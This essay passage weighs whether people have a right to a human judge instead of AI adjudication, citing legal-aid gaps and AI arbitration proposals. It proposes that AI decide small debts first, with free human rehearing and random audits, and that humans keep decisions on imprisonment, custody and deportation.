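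One argument for such a right is that a judge can recognise when a rule produces an unjust result and has the authority to do something about it. A political argument is that voters may not accept judgment by a machine they cannot influence through appointments, a doubt Posner and Saran raise in *Silicon Formalism* even though they found GPT-4o competent. People may also accept losing more readily if someone has listened to them and can answer for the decision. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* similarly argues for keeping a human responsible, since AI has no professional responsibility of its own.

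The case against starts with the shortcomings of the current system. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. The freelancer who used Garfield said she had expected recovering her money to be "too stressful, expensive and time-consuming". A right to a judge does little for people who can't afford to go to court. Overworked judges also make mistakes. When Bridget McCormack, who leads the AAA, was chief justice of Michigan, she used to review complaints that lower-court judges had ignored key evidence, according to The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT*.

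AI can meet much of this need without deciding anything. Garfield's software helps a person bring a claim, and a judge still rules on it. The argument from cost is therefore stronger for AI that advises and drafts than for AI that judges. But if cheap drafting brings many more claims, the courts may be unable to keep up, which would strengthen the case for automating some decisions.

A sensible compromise for small debts would be to let AI decide first and give either side the right to a free rehearing by a judge who has not seen the AI's decision. If 15% of cases were reheard, judges would hear 150 cases in every 1,000 instead of all of them. The court would also need to check a random sample of unchallenged cases, because people who are poor, ill or unsure of the language may accept a wrong decision without complaint.

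The compromise is much harder to defend when the state can imprison someone, take away their children or deport them. These decisions often depend on standards such as reasonableness or a child's best interests, and researchers have not agreed on how to show that a model applies such standards reliably. The person also hasn't agreed to the process, and a later rehearing cannot undo months in prison. They have a strong claim to a human decision even if AI makes fewer measurable errors, but only if the judge has time to consider the case. A rule that only requires a human signature doesn't ensure this, because a judge could sign 60 AI drafts an hour.
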